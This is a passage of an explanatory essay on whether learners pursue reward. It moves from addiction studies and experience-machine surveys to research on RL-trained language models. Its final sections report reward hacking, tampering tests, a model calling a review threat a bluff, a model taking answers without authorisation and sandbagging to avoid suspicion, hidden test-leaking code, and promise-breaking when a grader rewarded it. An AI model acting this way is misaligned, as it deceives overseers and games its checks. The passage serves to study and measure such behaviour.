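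Patients often don't keep to the arrangement. In Fuller and colleagues' 1986 trial of 605 American veterans, only about a fifth took disulfiram as prescribed, and those offered it were no more likely to stay sober than those who weren't. A naltrexone tablet is just as easy to skip, but an injection lasts a month. In a 2011 study, Krupitsky and colleagues gave 250 Russian patients monthly injections of naltrexone or placebo. The median patient on naltrexone was free of opioids in 90% of weeks, compared with 35% on placebo. Russia doesn't allow methadone treatment, so these patients had fewer alternatives than patients elsewhere, and families probably pressured some of them.

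In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024) offers a theory of why someone would take the tablet in the morning and regret it at night. He argues that addictive rewards work through the same process as other rewards and differ only in that people prefer them temporarily. One cause of this temporary preference is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward of size A that is D days away is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures the person's impatience.

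Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 6, a clear head the next day is worth 10, and k is 1. A week ahead, the drinking is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and the clear head 10/9 = 1.11, so the person plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drinking is worth 6 and the clear head only 10/2 = 5. The preference reverses half a day before the drinking. A tablet at breakfast, if the person takes it, can therefore commit them to sobriety while they still prefer it.

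Both options in this example are amounts of reward, so a person who cared only about reward but discounted it hyperbolically would also take disulfiram. Taking it is therefore limited as evidence in the same way as refusing an untried drug, except that people who take disulfiram have already felt the reward.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. The addict has a further desire about these desires, which is to act on the second. When he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than his own will has made him do it. Frankfurt compares him with a willing addict, who is glad of his craving, and with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

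All three take the drug, so counting doses wouldn't tell them apart. Turner's choice test has the same limit. An unwilling addict who reliably took the reward without the outcome would count as a reward optimizer, even though he would wish he weren't one. Ainslie's theory might explain some of these cases as a change of mind over time. It fits the woman with the thalamic electrode, who gave up her stimulator and then demanded it back, better than it fits someone who hates the craving while giving in to it.

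### A pull that outlasts the pleasure

Robinson and Berridge's *incentive-sensitization theory*, published in 1993, tries to explain how a person could get into this position. According to the theory, repeated use of a drug makes the brain systems behind "wanting" overreact to the drug and above all to its cues, such as a pipe or a street corner. The systems behind "liking" don't change in the same way, so the drug can attract a person more and more while giving them the same pleasure as before, or less. This overreaction can last for years after the last dose.

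Robinson found that a rat reacts more strongly to amphetamine if it has had the drug before, and that this effect can last for over a year. It often doesn't appear when the rat gets the drug in an unfamiliar place, which would help explain why so many soldiers lost interest in heroin after leaving Vietnam. Boileau and colleagues reported in 2006 that healthy men released more dopamine in response to amphetamine after a few earlier doses, and still did a year later.

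A 1991 experiment by Lamb and colleagues is more direct evidence of "wanting" without "liking". Men with a history of heroin use pressed a lever thousands of times for an injection of morphine so weak that they reported no effect. They didn't keep pressing for a placebo.

Brain scans of addicted people support the theory less well. Several groups found that cocaine users who had stopped taking the drug released less dopamine than other people when given a stimulant, whereas the theory suggests they should release more. Robinson and Berridge's defenders can reply that the scanner contains none of the usual drug cues, but that explanation needs to be tested with the cues present. The theory also has to be consistent with high remission rates. If the sensitized attraction to the drug lasts for years, most addicted people must find something that outweighs it or avoid the cues.

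If the theory is right, a heavy drug user isn't necessarily seeking a reward signal or pleasure. The signal has made certain objects and places attractive, much as it does with food, but to an extreme degree.

### Disease or choice

Many American researchers and health officials describe addiction as a chronic, relapsing brain disease. *Drug Dependence, a Chronic Medical Illness* compares it with well-studied illnesses that doctors can treat but not yet cure. Heyman quotes the paper's conclusion that treatment works best when patients stay in care without a time limit, but he defends the opposing view that addicts make choices the way other people do, and that most stop when the drawbacks become too great.

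Some of the best evidence for the disease account comes from brain injuries. Naqvi and colleagues (2007) studied smokers who had brain damage. Among those with damage to the insula, 13 quit, and 12 of them did so easily, with no lasting urge to smoke. Among those with damage elsewhere, 19 quit, but only 4 of them found it that easy. So the urge depends on the insula, and damage there can remove it without any change in the price of cigarettes or the reasons to stop. Genes also account for roughly half of the variation in the risk of addiction, according to twin studies.

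Heyman's case rests mainly on the surveys. In the one from the early 1980s, the remission rate for drug disorders was higher than the average for other psychiatric disorders at every age he compared. Lifelong care can't explain most of these recoveries, because most of these people never get much care. The Associated Press' *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use* (2026) quotes a treatment advocate as saying that well over 80% of people who needed treatment in the past year didn't get it. Having a lot to lose also helps people recover. In American programmes for addicted doctors, who can lose their licence if they fail a drug test, about four in five of those who return to work have no positive test over five years.

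Much of this evidence doesn't decide between the two accounts. All learning changes the brain, so a brain difference can't by itself show that someone has lost the power to choose, and genes influence many voluntary behaviours. But the children with Tourette syndrome show that a disorder can also respond to incentives. The accounts disagree about what happens to people who get no treatment, and the surveys support Heyman on this, at least against the claim that addiction normally lasts for life. They provide less evidence about the minority who keep using for decades. About 5% of people who become dependent on cocaine are still heavy users well into their forties, and their addiction can fairly be called chronic.

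Ainslie's theory combines parts of both views. Addicts choose by the ordinary process, but they reject that same choice at most other times, which is a reason to call addiction a disorder.

### What else affects the figures

Cocaine users quit far sooner than smokers do, even though cocaine is the stronger reward. Cigarettes have been legal, cheap and sold everywhere. Smoking rarely leads to the loss of a job or a marriage, and its worst effects on health come decades later. Cocaine users face high prices, arrest and disgrace much sooner. The difference in quitting shows how much these pressures matter, so a drug's remission rate doesn't measure the strength of its reward.

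Stigma also affects what people admit to an interviewer. Anthony and colleagues thought their estimates would have been higher if they could have corrected for users who did not report their drug use. SAMHSA's *2025 NSDUH Annual National Report* (2026) covers only civilians living outside institutions, so it leaves out prisoners, many of whom have had serious drug problems.

Poverty is associated with dependence at several stages. In the 1994 study, people earning under $20,000 a year had about twice the odds of having been dependent on an illicit or misused drug as people earning $70,000 or more. Those out of work had about three times the odds of those with jobs. Dependence can itself cause low income and unemployment, so these figures alone don't show which came first. *Transitions in Illicit Drug Use Status Over 3 Years* reports that among people who had tried cannabis or cocaine, those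 with more income and education were less likely to become dependent. Heyman's curves for cocaine imply that Black Americans remit at about half the rate of white Americans. Differences in jobs, neighbourhoods and policing might explain this gap, which no theory of reward signals predicts.

It is also often unclear what a drug does for the person who takes it. Heroin dulls pain and fear, alcohol calms anxiety, and each relieves its own withdrawal symptoms. Relief reinforces behaviour, as pleasure does, so a reward signal may be involved in all these cases. But a soldier who smoked heroin to get through the war and stopped when he got home may have wanted his fear to end, and had little interest in the drug once the fear was gone.

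## The experience machine and what people say they would choose

A soldier who smokes heroin to stop being afraid is seeking a feeling or relief from one. According to *psychological hedonism*, everyone is always ultimately doing the same, because the only thing people want for its own sake is their own pleasure, including relief from pain. They also want food, money and friends, but only as means to pleasure. If pleasure and the reward signal were closely tied, the theory would come close to the claim that people want their own reward signals.

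### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, attacked this theory in sermons he published in 1726. He argued that people enjoy eating food and don't enjoy swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting what the appetite was for, so the appetite must have existed before the pleasure and must have been for the food.

Butler's reply works well against the common mistake of concluding that someone who enjoyed helping a friend did it for the enjoyment. A person who simply wanted the friend to be well would enjoy it too, and a person who didn't care about the friend might have had nothing to enjoy. Similarly, the reward signal that follows a pellet doesn't show that the rat was working for the signal.

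The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that Butler's reply fails to refute hedonism. Some pleasures need no earlier desire, since a person can enjoy the smell of violets without having wanted to smell anything. More seriously, a person can want food before feeling the pleasure of eating and still want it only as a means to that pleasure. A hedonist would say that the person wanted pleasure, expected food to provide it, and therefore wanted food. Butler showed at most that people want things other than pleasure, not that they want any of those things for their own sake.

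To show that, we would have to separate the pleasure from the things that usually bring it and see whether people choose the pleasure or the things.

### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine stimulates the user's brain to produce any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user floats in a tank the whole time with electrodes attached, and believes that it is all really happening. Other people can use the machines too, so nobody has to stay behind to look after them. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he suggested three reasons:

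- People want to do certain things, and the experience of doing them isn't enough.
- They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor much of anything else.
- They don't want to live in a world that contains nothing deeper than what people have made.

If people cared only about their experiences, they would accept the machine, since it offers better ones than ordinary life. Most people refuse, so they must care about something else. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out a version of this argument that makes its empirical claims explicit. It makes two assumptions, either of which could be false: that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and that the best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself.

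Philosophers have mostly used the machine against a different theory, that only pleasure makes a person's life go well. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, objects that this use depends on two meanings of "matters". Something can matter to people because they care about it, or because it is good for them, and people often care about things that do them no good. But psychological hedonism is a claim about what people care about, so this objection doesn't protect it. Silverstein accepts that the machine shows people care about more than their experiences.

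Sober and Wilson were less convinced, because a hedonist can explain the refusal by how people feel while they are deciding. The thought of leaving one's life for a tank is unpleasant, and the thought of staying is a relief. Nozick had dismissed a similar idea because a few moments of distress are nothing compared with a lifetime of bliss. His answer works against a hedonist who thinks people add up all their future pleasure, but not against one who thinks they simply follow whichever thought feels better now.

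This second kind of hedonism is hard to refute, because one can always say that a person chose whatever felt better to think about. It also raises Butler's question again, since someone who wanted only pleasure would have no obvious reason to find the thought of a blissful life in a tank unpleasant. The distress makes more sense if the person already cares about something they would lose.

Nozick later made an argument that doesn't depend on the machine. In a passage reprinted in *The Experience Machine*, he claims that people would give up some happiness for a life that gets better rather than worse. Suppose one life has happiness of 1, 2 and 3 in successive periods, and another has 3, 2 and 1. The totals are equal, but a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 per period would choose the declining life, which is worth 5.61 at the start against 5.23 for the improving one. If Nozick is right,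 people don't maximise discounted happiness, though they could still care only about their experiences and the order they come in.

### What the surveys found

Nozick didn't test his prediction, but other researchers have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a reversed version, in which a stranger tells people that their whole life has been a simulation and offers to disconnect them. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. He told some that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, others that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and the rest nothing about their real life.

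Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students either Nozick's own case or one of several modified versions. In one version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. He must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it, and the students say which would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

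*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), workshop slides that had not gone through peer review, reports what American adults said would be best for themselves. Some of them also read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. The table adds a short version of Nozick's case that Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested in 2018, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. It also includes the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether they would enter the machine.

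| Survey | Respondents | Version | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already connected, real life in prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already connected, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Already connected, real life not described | 54% |
| Weijers, 2013 | 79 students | Nozick's case | 84% |
| Weijers, 2013 | 77 students | Boris, much happier in the machine | 45% |
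| Hindriks and Douven | Not listed here | Short version of Nozick's case | 71% |
| Rowland | 81 people online | Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 people online | Much happier in the machine | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 people online | Same, with family and friends in machines | 32% |
| PhilPapers | Philosophers | Would you enter? | About 77% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as the result of De Brigard's reversed case, but that figure comes only from the prison version. It is weak evidence that people don't care about reality, since hardly anyone wants to go to prison.

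The philosophers' answers aren't much better evidence than laypeople's. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested the idea that training protects philosophers from bias and found evidence against it. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople misread or embellished the scenario. Philosophers have also usually read about the machine in textbooks that present refusal as the right answer.

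### Distrust of the machine

Many people refuse the machine because they don't believe the description. They worry that it will break down or won't make them happy. About 34% of the students who chose reality in Weijers's test of Nozick's case gave reasons of this kind. Another 10% seemed to add frightening details of their own, and 9% said it would be depressing to come out every two years, as users do in the 1974 version.

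If we leave out the 34%, about 44 of the remaining 57 students (77%) still chose reality. Leaving out the other two groups as well lowers the figure to about 70%. Both figures assume that the students who accepted the machine made no such mistakes, and that people know their own reasons, which they often don't. They also leave out some answers that may have been good. Weijers counted students who called the machine unnatural among those with overactive imaginations, although its artificiality is close to what Nozick thought people objected to.

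So distrust accounts for some of the refusals, but on these figures not for most of them.

### Preferring what one already has

*Status quo bias* is an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could easily swap it for the other, but only about 10% did. Psychologists attribute results like this to people giving losses roughly twice the weight of equal gains.

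Suppose someone values their present life at 10, and the bias doubles the weight they give to losing it. They would turn down a machine life worth 15 but accept one worth 25. If their present life were already on the machine, they would turn down a real life worth 15. The bias can explain both refusals to connect and refusals to disconnect. But Nozick's machine can supply any experience, and it is not obvious why so many people would value that at less than twice their ordinary life, unless they doubted the machine or cared about something it couldn't supply.

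De Brigard took his results as evidence that people prefer the life they know, whether or not it is real. Rowland objects that the reversed case doesn't remove this bias, because it now favours the machine. If the bias were equally strong in both directions, the unbiased share choosing reality would lie between the 84% in Nozick's case and the 54% in the reversed one, at around 70%. This is a rough guess, and with 24 students, the 54% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. De Brigard's machine also supplied an ordinary life, so students who left it weren't giving up bliss.

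Weijers tried to reduce the bias step by step. Rewriting Nozick's case to remove distractions lowered the share choosing reality by 16 points. Asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves lowered it by another 12 points, and saying that the stranger had already spent equal time in the machine and in reality lowered it by 12 more. Only the last change deals with the status quo alone.

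Asking about a stranger may also change the question. Löhr found that some people who refused the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it. They may be less biased about strangers, but they may also want something for themselves, such as a real achievement, that they don't feel entitled to demand of someone else. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, and a person can think the machine would be best for themselves and still not want it.

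Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how hedonists have used these results to argue that no widespread intuition counts against hedonism. Rowland replies that people can value both pleasure and reality, and give pleasure more weight. Such people would choose the machine for Boris when it made him much happier and reality when it didn't, which is the pattern in the table. De Brigard's results fit this pattern too, since far more students chose to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

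Rowland's own survey did not let respondents answer that the two lives were equally good. But respondents with no preference should have split about evenly, and 73 of the 81 chose reality. Only one of those 73 said, when explaining their answer, that it made no difference. Choosing reality did not require giving up any happiness, however, so even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters would choose it, in case reality matters too. The survey therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much happiness they would give up for it.

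### Real people and copies of them

Other critics think people refuse the machine because they don't want to give up their family and friends. Kawall (1999) points out in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being* that most people would also refuse a happier and more productive life in the real world if it meant never seeing their family and friends again. In Weijers's later survey, the share choosing reality fell from 58% to 32% when respondents read that everyone close to them had gone into machines.

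This is a good reason to doubt that people care about reality in the abstract, but it gives little support to psychological hedonism. The machine in this survey supplied contact with improved versions of the user's favourite people, whom the user couldn't tell from the originals. Someone who stays out of the machine for the sake of their actual sister therefore wants more than the experience of having a sister.

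Status quo bias also makes refusing the machine weaker evidence for the value of reality, but a person who turns down a more pleasant life to keep the one they have isn't simply pursuing pleasure either. A hedonist could reply that such people are trying to get the most pleasure but misjudge how to get it. That may be true of those who distrust the machine, but it is less convincing for people who accept that they would be happier inside and still refuse.

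Correcting for distrust and bias therefore weakens the preference for reality, and in some versions most respondents chose the machine. But about a third of respondents still said they would stay out in the version least favourable to reality, where the machine was much more enjoyable and everyone they loved was already gone.

### How pleasure could have taught people to refuse it

In his main reply to Nozick, Silverstein accepts that people want to stay in contact with reality and asks where this desire came from. He draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who think that happiness shapes desires much as reward shapes habits, strengthening desires that lead to happiness and weakening those that lead to unhappiness. A student might take up philosophy because it is enjoyable, come to want it for its own sake, and keep at it for some time after the enjoyment has gone.

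He combines this with the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own pleasure tend to get less of it. An artist absorbed in painting enjoys the work more than one who keeps checking whether it is enjoyable. If Sidgwick is right, experience will gradually weaken a direct desire for pleasure and strengthen desires for things like friendship and knowledge.

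The desire to stay in touch with reality could have formed in the same way. People repeatedly find that being deceived ends badly, so they come to dislike deception itself. The experience machine is an unusual case in which deception has no painful consequences and aiming at one's own happiness works. People refuse it because they learned their desires in a world without such machines.

In learning theory terms, happiness here corresponds to the reward signal and desires to learned values. A person who refuses the machine is like the planner that scored outcomes by their learned values and did not press the button.

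The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Silverstein's argument depends on psychological hedonism, and that people's refusal of the machine is a counterexample to that theory. The objection seems to confuse psychological hedonism, which is about what people ultimately want, with Silverstein's claim about how their desires formed. He says explicitly that people come to want things other than happiness for their own sake. A person whose love of truth grew entirely out of pleasant experiences can still give up pleasure for truth. Refusing the machine is evidence about what people want, but it can't show that pleasure played no part in forming their desires.

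Silverstein goes further, arguing that if all our desires exist because of happiness, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself. This doesn't follow, because the process that selected a desire need not be what makes its object worth having. Similarly, a taste for sweetness isn't a desire for genetic fitness. The premise is doubtful too, because the men who pressed a lever for morphine they couldn't feel seem to have wanted something that gave them no pleasure at the time.

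Silverstein's account makes a testable prediction. He expects that repeated unpleasant experiences would eventually end his desire to study philosophy. Similarly, someone who tried the machine many times, and each time remembered how good it was, should become less attached to reality. The surveys can't test this. Weijers's stories tell respondents that they have already tried a machine, but reading this doesn't provide the reinforcement that the prediction depends on.

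### A simulated life is not a reward signal

The experience machine supplies experiences, and the user's brain responds to them in the usual way. A simulated friend presumably triggers the reward signal because the user believes the friend is real. The machine is therefore closer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which falsifies what an agent observes, than to an electrode that produces the signal directly. Someone might enter the machine to feel that they had written a great novel, and have no interest in the reward signal without that experience.

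Some variants of the experience machine come closer to offering reward alone. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on an internet forum, describes a machine that gives maximal pleasure for a very long life and nothing else, aboard a spacecraft where nobody can interfere with it. According to the essay, most people say no, though this is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. The essay also warns that people can be wrong about their own desires.

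Hindriks and Douven also asked people whether they would take a pill that produces pleasant experiences. The pill would leave them in the real world and mainly change how they felt there. About 53% said they would take it, compared with 29% for the machine. Taking the pill wouldn't mean giving up friends or work, so accepting it doesn't show that a person would choose pleasure over those things. The refusals are more surprising. Some people probably distrusted the pill as they would any drug, but others may want their feelings to fit what is happening. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* recounts a conversation in which the futurist Greg Stock predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery. The writer agreed that they might be more fun than research but said he would make sure never to take them. This is reasonable on de Font-Reaulx's view of reward as evidence, because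 joy from a pill doesn't indicate that the person has discovered anything.

Even the pill offers pleasure, but a reward signal need not be pleasant. No survey described here asked people whether they would want a signal that strengthened their behaviour but felt like nothing. Few would probably say yes.

People's answers about an imaginary machine may also be a poor guide to what they would do. The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people filling in a questionnaire can't put themselves in the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is an advantage, because calm people judge better. That is a fair reply if the question is what is worth wanting, but an account of what people do want has to include the fear or temptation they would feel in front of a real machine.

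Behaviour in existing virtual worlds is only weak evidence of whether people would choose the experience machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to Second Life, an online world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. But its users know that it is a simulation, meet real people there and can log off whenever they like, so they give up much less than Nozick's machine would require.

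The surveys also cover only people who have never felt what the machine offers. Before her operation, the woman with the thalamic electrode might well have said no if someone had described her later life and asked whether she would choose it.

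## Tests on AI models trained by reinforcement

Researchers can save copies of an AI model at several stages of training, change what some copies have learned, and give them all the same task. Nobody could run a similar test on the woman with the thalamic electrode, because it would have meant making two copies of her, teaching them different things about the current, and seeing which one turned the dial more.

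Most of the recent tests use *language models*, which first learn to predict text from a vast collection of writing in a stage called *pretraining*. Developers then train many of these models further by reinforcement. The model attempts a task, such as writing a computer program, and a *grader* scores the result. The grader can be a person, another model or a set of automatic checks. The training algorithm turns the score into a reward and makes high-scoring outputs more likely, much as REINFORCE did with lever presses. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this *chain of thought*.

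### Three behaviours called reward hacking

AI models sometimes cheat on their tasks. People usually call this "reward hacking", a phrase that covers several behaviours, though it makes it sound as if the models want reward.

In *specification gaming*, a model meets the literal requirements of a task in a way its designer did not intend. For example, programmers check code with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A model that copies those answers into its code passes the tests without solving the problem. It may do this only because similar tricks earned reward in training, without representing a grader.

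In *reward-seeking*, a model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. This needn't involve cheating, because a model that believes its grader rewards honest work will do honest work, at least as far as the grader can tell.

A model could also pursue the number that the training algorithm uses, regardless of how the grader judges its work. The clearest sign would be *reward tampering*, in which the model changes the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward, for instance by making the reward function return the largest number the computer can store. This would be the closest AI equivalent of wireheading.

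Turner thinks the behavior observed so far is almost purely specification gaming, in which a model finds a bad way to complete the task, such as copying answers into its code. If so, it doesn't contradict *Reward is not the optimization target*, which was about learners that reliably choose reward without the completed task.

Some cases are hard to classify. In one, a model had to minimise the time a computation took, and it overwrote the timer to return zero. One critic of Turner's distinction thought this looked more like hacking the reward than gaming a specification. Another participant replied that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, not part of it. On that view, the model altered its input, as Ring and Orseau's agent does with its delusion box.

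The model might have overwritten the timer because it wanted a low reading, the grader's approval or a high reward, and we can't tell which from the label. Researchers could narrow this down by telling the model that the grader uses a separate clock. If the model wanted only approval, it would then have no reason to overwrite the timer.

Other critics agree that current models aren't pure reward optimizers but think they have moved in that direction. In their view, a model like OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task," which can include tampering with the test code, and it will try methods that training never rewarded. It probably wouldn't bypass its reward mechanism if it could, but "solving the task" in this loose sense is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant.

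### An early test of tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested directly for tampering by training one of the company's Claude models on tasks meant to lead it gradually towards changing its own reward function. The model changed the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

Turner counts this as support for his prediction that trained systems won't primarily pursue their reward signal. The result is good evidence that this model had no strong interest in the signal, since the training was meant to encourage tampering, but it is weaker evidence about the much more capable models of 2026. A low rate of tampering in a test also doesn't guarantee a low rate after further training. If tampering raised the reward that the algorithm used, even a few successes could make it more common, as a single accidental press did for the greedy learner.

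Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a learner wouldn't have thoughts about reward early in training, so reinforcement would have no such thoughts to strengthen. Language models don't fit this argument, because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement training begins. That text also includes many stories in which clever AI systems pursue reward, and the models may come to behave like those systems. Language models have also turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so he thinks someone who tried could probably train one to put reward first, though he still predicts that this won't happen spontaneously.

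### Reasoning about the grader

After pretraining o3, OpenAI trained it by reinforcement to improve its abilities, saving copies called *checkpoints* during the process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a test of a late checkpoint that had not had any safety training. A user asked it for an odd number, but a block of data after the request suggested that a grader would reward an even one. The model reasoned about the conflict and gave an even number.

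*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines this kind of conflict more systematically. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or OpenAI's released o3 did. It followed hints about a "reward", and increasingly about a "score" or "grade", but not about a "cost" or "loss". It even deciphered and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The model still sometimes followed the hint when told that this would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. In some cases it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff.

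This comes close to Turner's choice test, because the model gives up the requested answer for a hinted reward. But the model may have taken the hint as a sign of what the user really wanted. The results for "cost" and "loss" show only that it doesn't follow every hint it finds.

Developers have reported similar behaviour in newer models. Højmark and colleagues review several of Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports that accompany its models:

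- Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.
- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
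- Claude Fable 5 represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The Fable 5 result is the most informative of these because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. Anthropic found that suppressing the representation mostly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and did not greatly increase bad behaviour. Much of the awareness seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work. The Mythos case fits a wish to avoid suspicion better than a wish only for the highest score, though the model might also have expected to lose its score if anyone found out.

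A model's behaviour can suggest that it is targeting the grader even when it doesn't mention the grader. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

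A model's written reasoning does not reliably show its motives. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting "higher reward" might just mean doing well, or might be repeating how people write about AI. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't solve this problem alone, because a capable model may suspect a trick. When Højmark and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that a grader and users had conflicting preferences, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. It may have done so out of loyalty to the users, or because it guessed that the real grader rewards loyalty.

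### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about graders before testing them. They trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as articles, memos and textbooks, that presented a false claim as true. A document might mention in passing that OpenAI's automatic graders give higher scores to a certain style of code. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred, but never how an AI model behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

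The researchers used three style choices that make little difference to a program's quality: whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or a step-by-step loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether the code catches errors or stops when one occurs.

Teaching a model only what the grader wants isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may have concluded that users like them too. This problem arose in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, decided that the leadership would want to obey the law, and began writing them.

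The solution was to set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers call the resulting difference the *grader gap*:

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

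Here f is a style, such as comprehensions, and R is the share of a copy's outputs that use it. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always followed the users would have a gap of −100 points, and one that wrote comprehensions out of habit, whatever anyone preferred, would have a gap of 0.

A style that is already very common or very rare can't shift by many percentage points. Højmark and colleagues therefore mainly compared log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of the rates. A rise from 50 to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89 to 99% adds about 2.5.

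They applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from the same training run, again without safety training. The opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, and they also set these parties against one another. Three styles, six pairings and two directions required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. They ran each copy through 14 coding evaluations, some routine and others involving a conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report.

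On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents. The estimated probability of a rise was above 0.99 in each case. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. If reinforcement had simply made the model more obedient to anyone in the documents, those gaps could have grown as well.

The pattern was less consistent in individual evaluations. For example, the rise was clear in short programming tasks, but in coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%.

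### Honesty when the grader wants something else

Siding with a grader about quotation marks does little harm, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models on a conflict between honesty and completing a task. In one programming task, a model needed a restricted editing tool to finish, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The model could either keep its promise and leave the task unfinished or break the promise and finish.

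One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds, so the large difference isn't just a result of comparing percentages. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a second test, in which it faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators.

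The late checkpoint already broke promises before it read the documents, and believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed how often it did. A copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty usually kept its promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Both copies behaved this way because they were willing to follow the grader.

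The late checkpoint might instead be better at remembering the documents, which it mentioned more often in its reasoning. In the coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues looked only at outputs where the model had recalled someone's preference correctly, and the grader gap still grew. But this left very few outputs from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% in each of the ten evaluations they had added to their original four. The gap also grew when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length. Better memory may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

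This evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The released o3 also went through safety training, and results in the toy environment suggest that this reduced, or at least hid, its tendency to follow reward hints.

### Checking the measure on known cases

To test whether the method could detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues needed models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please. For comprehensions, for example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points.

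The version trained to please users did less well, and in three other evaluations it leaned slightly towards the grader. It still leaned less that way than the original gpt-oss-120b, so the training may have been too weak to reverse the original preference. The measure therefore seems better for detecting a change in a model than for establishing whom the model puts first.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, allowed a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on programming tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests, and both learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap for comprehensions in these models and in the original models, averaged over the three opposing parties.

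| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
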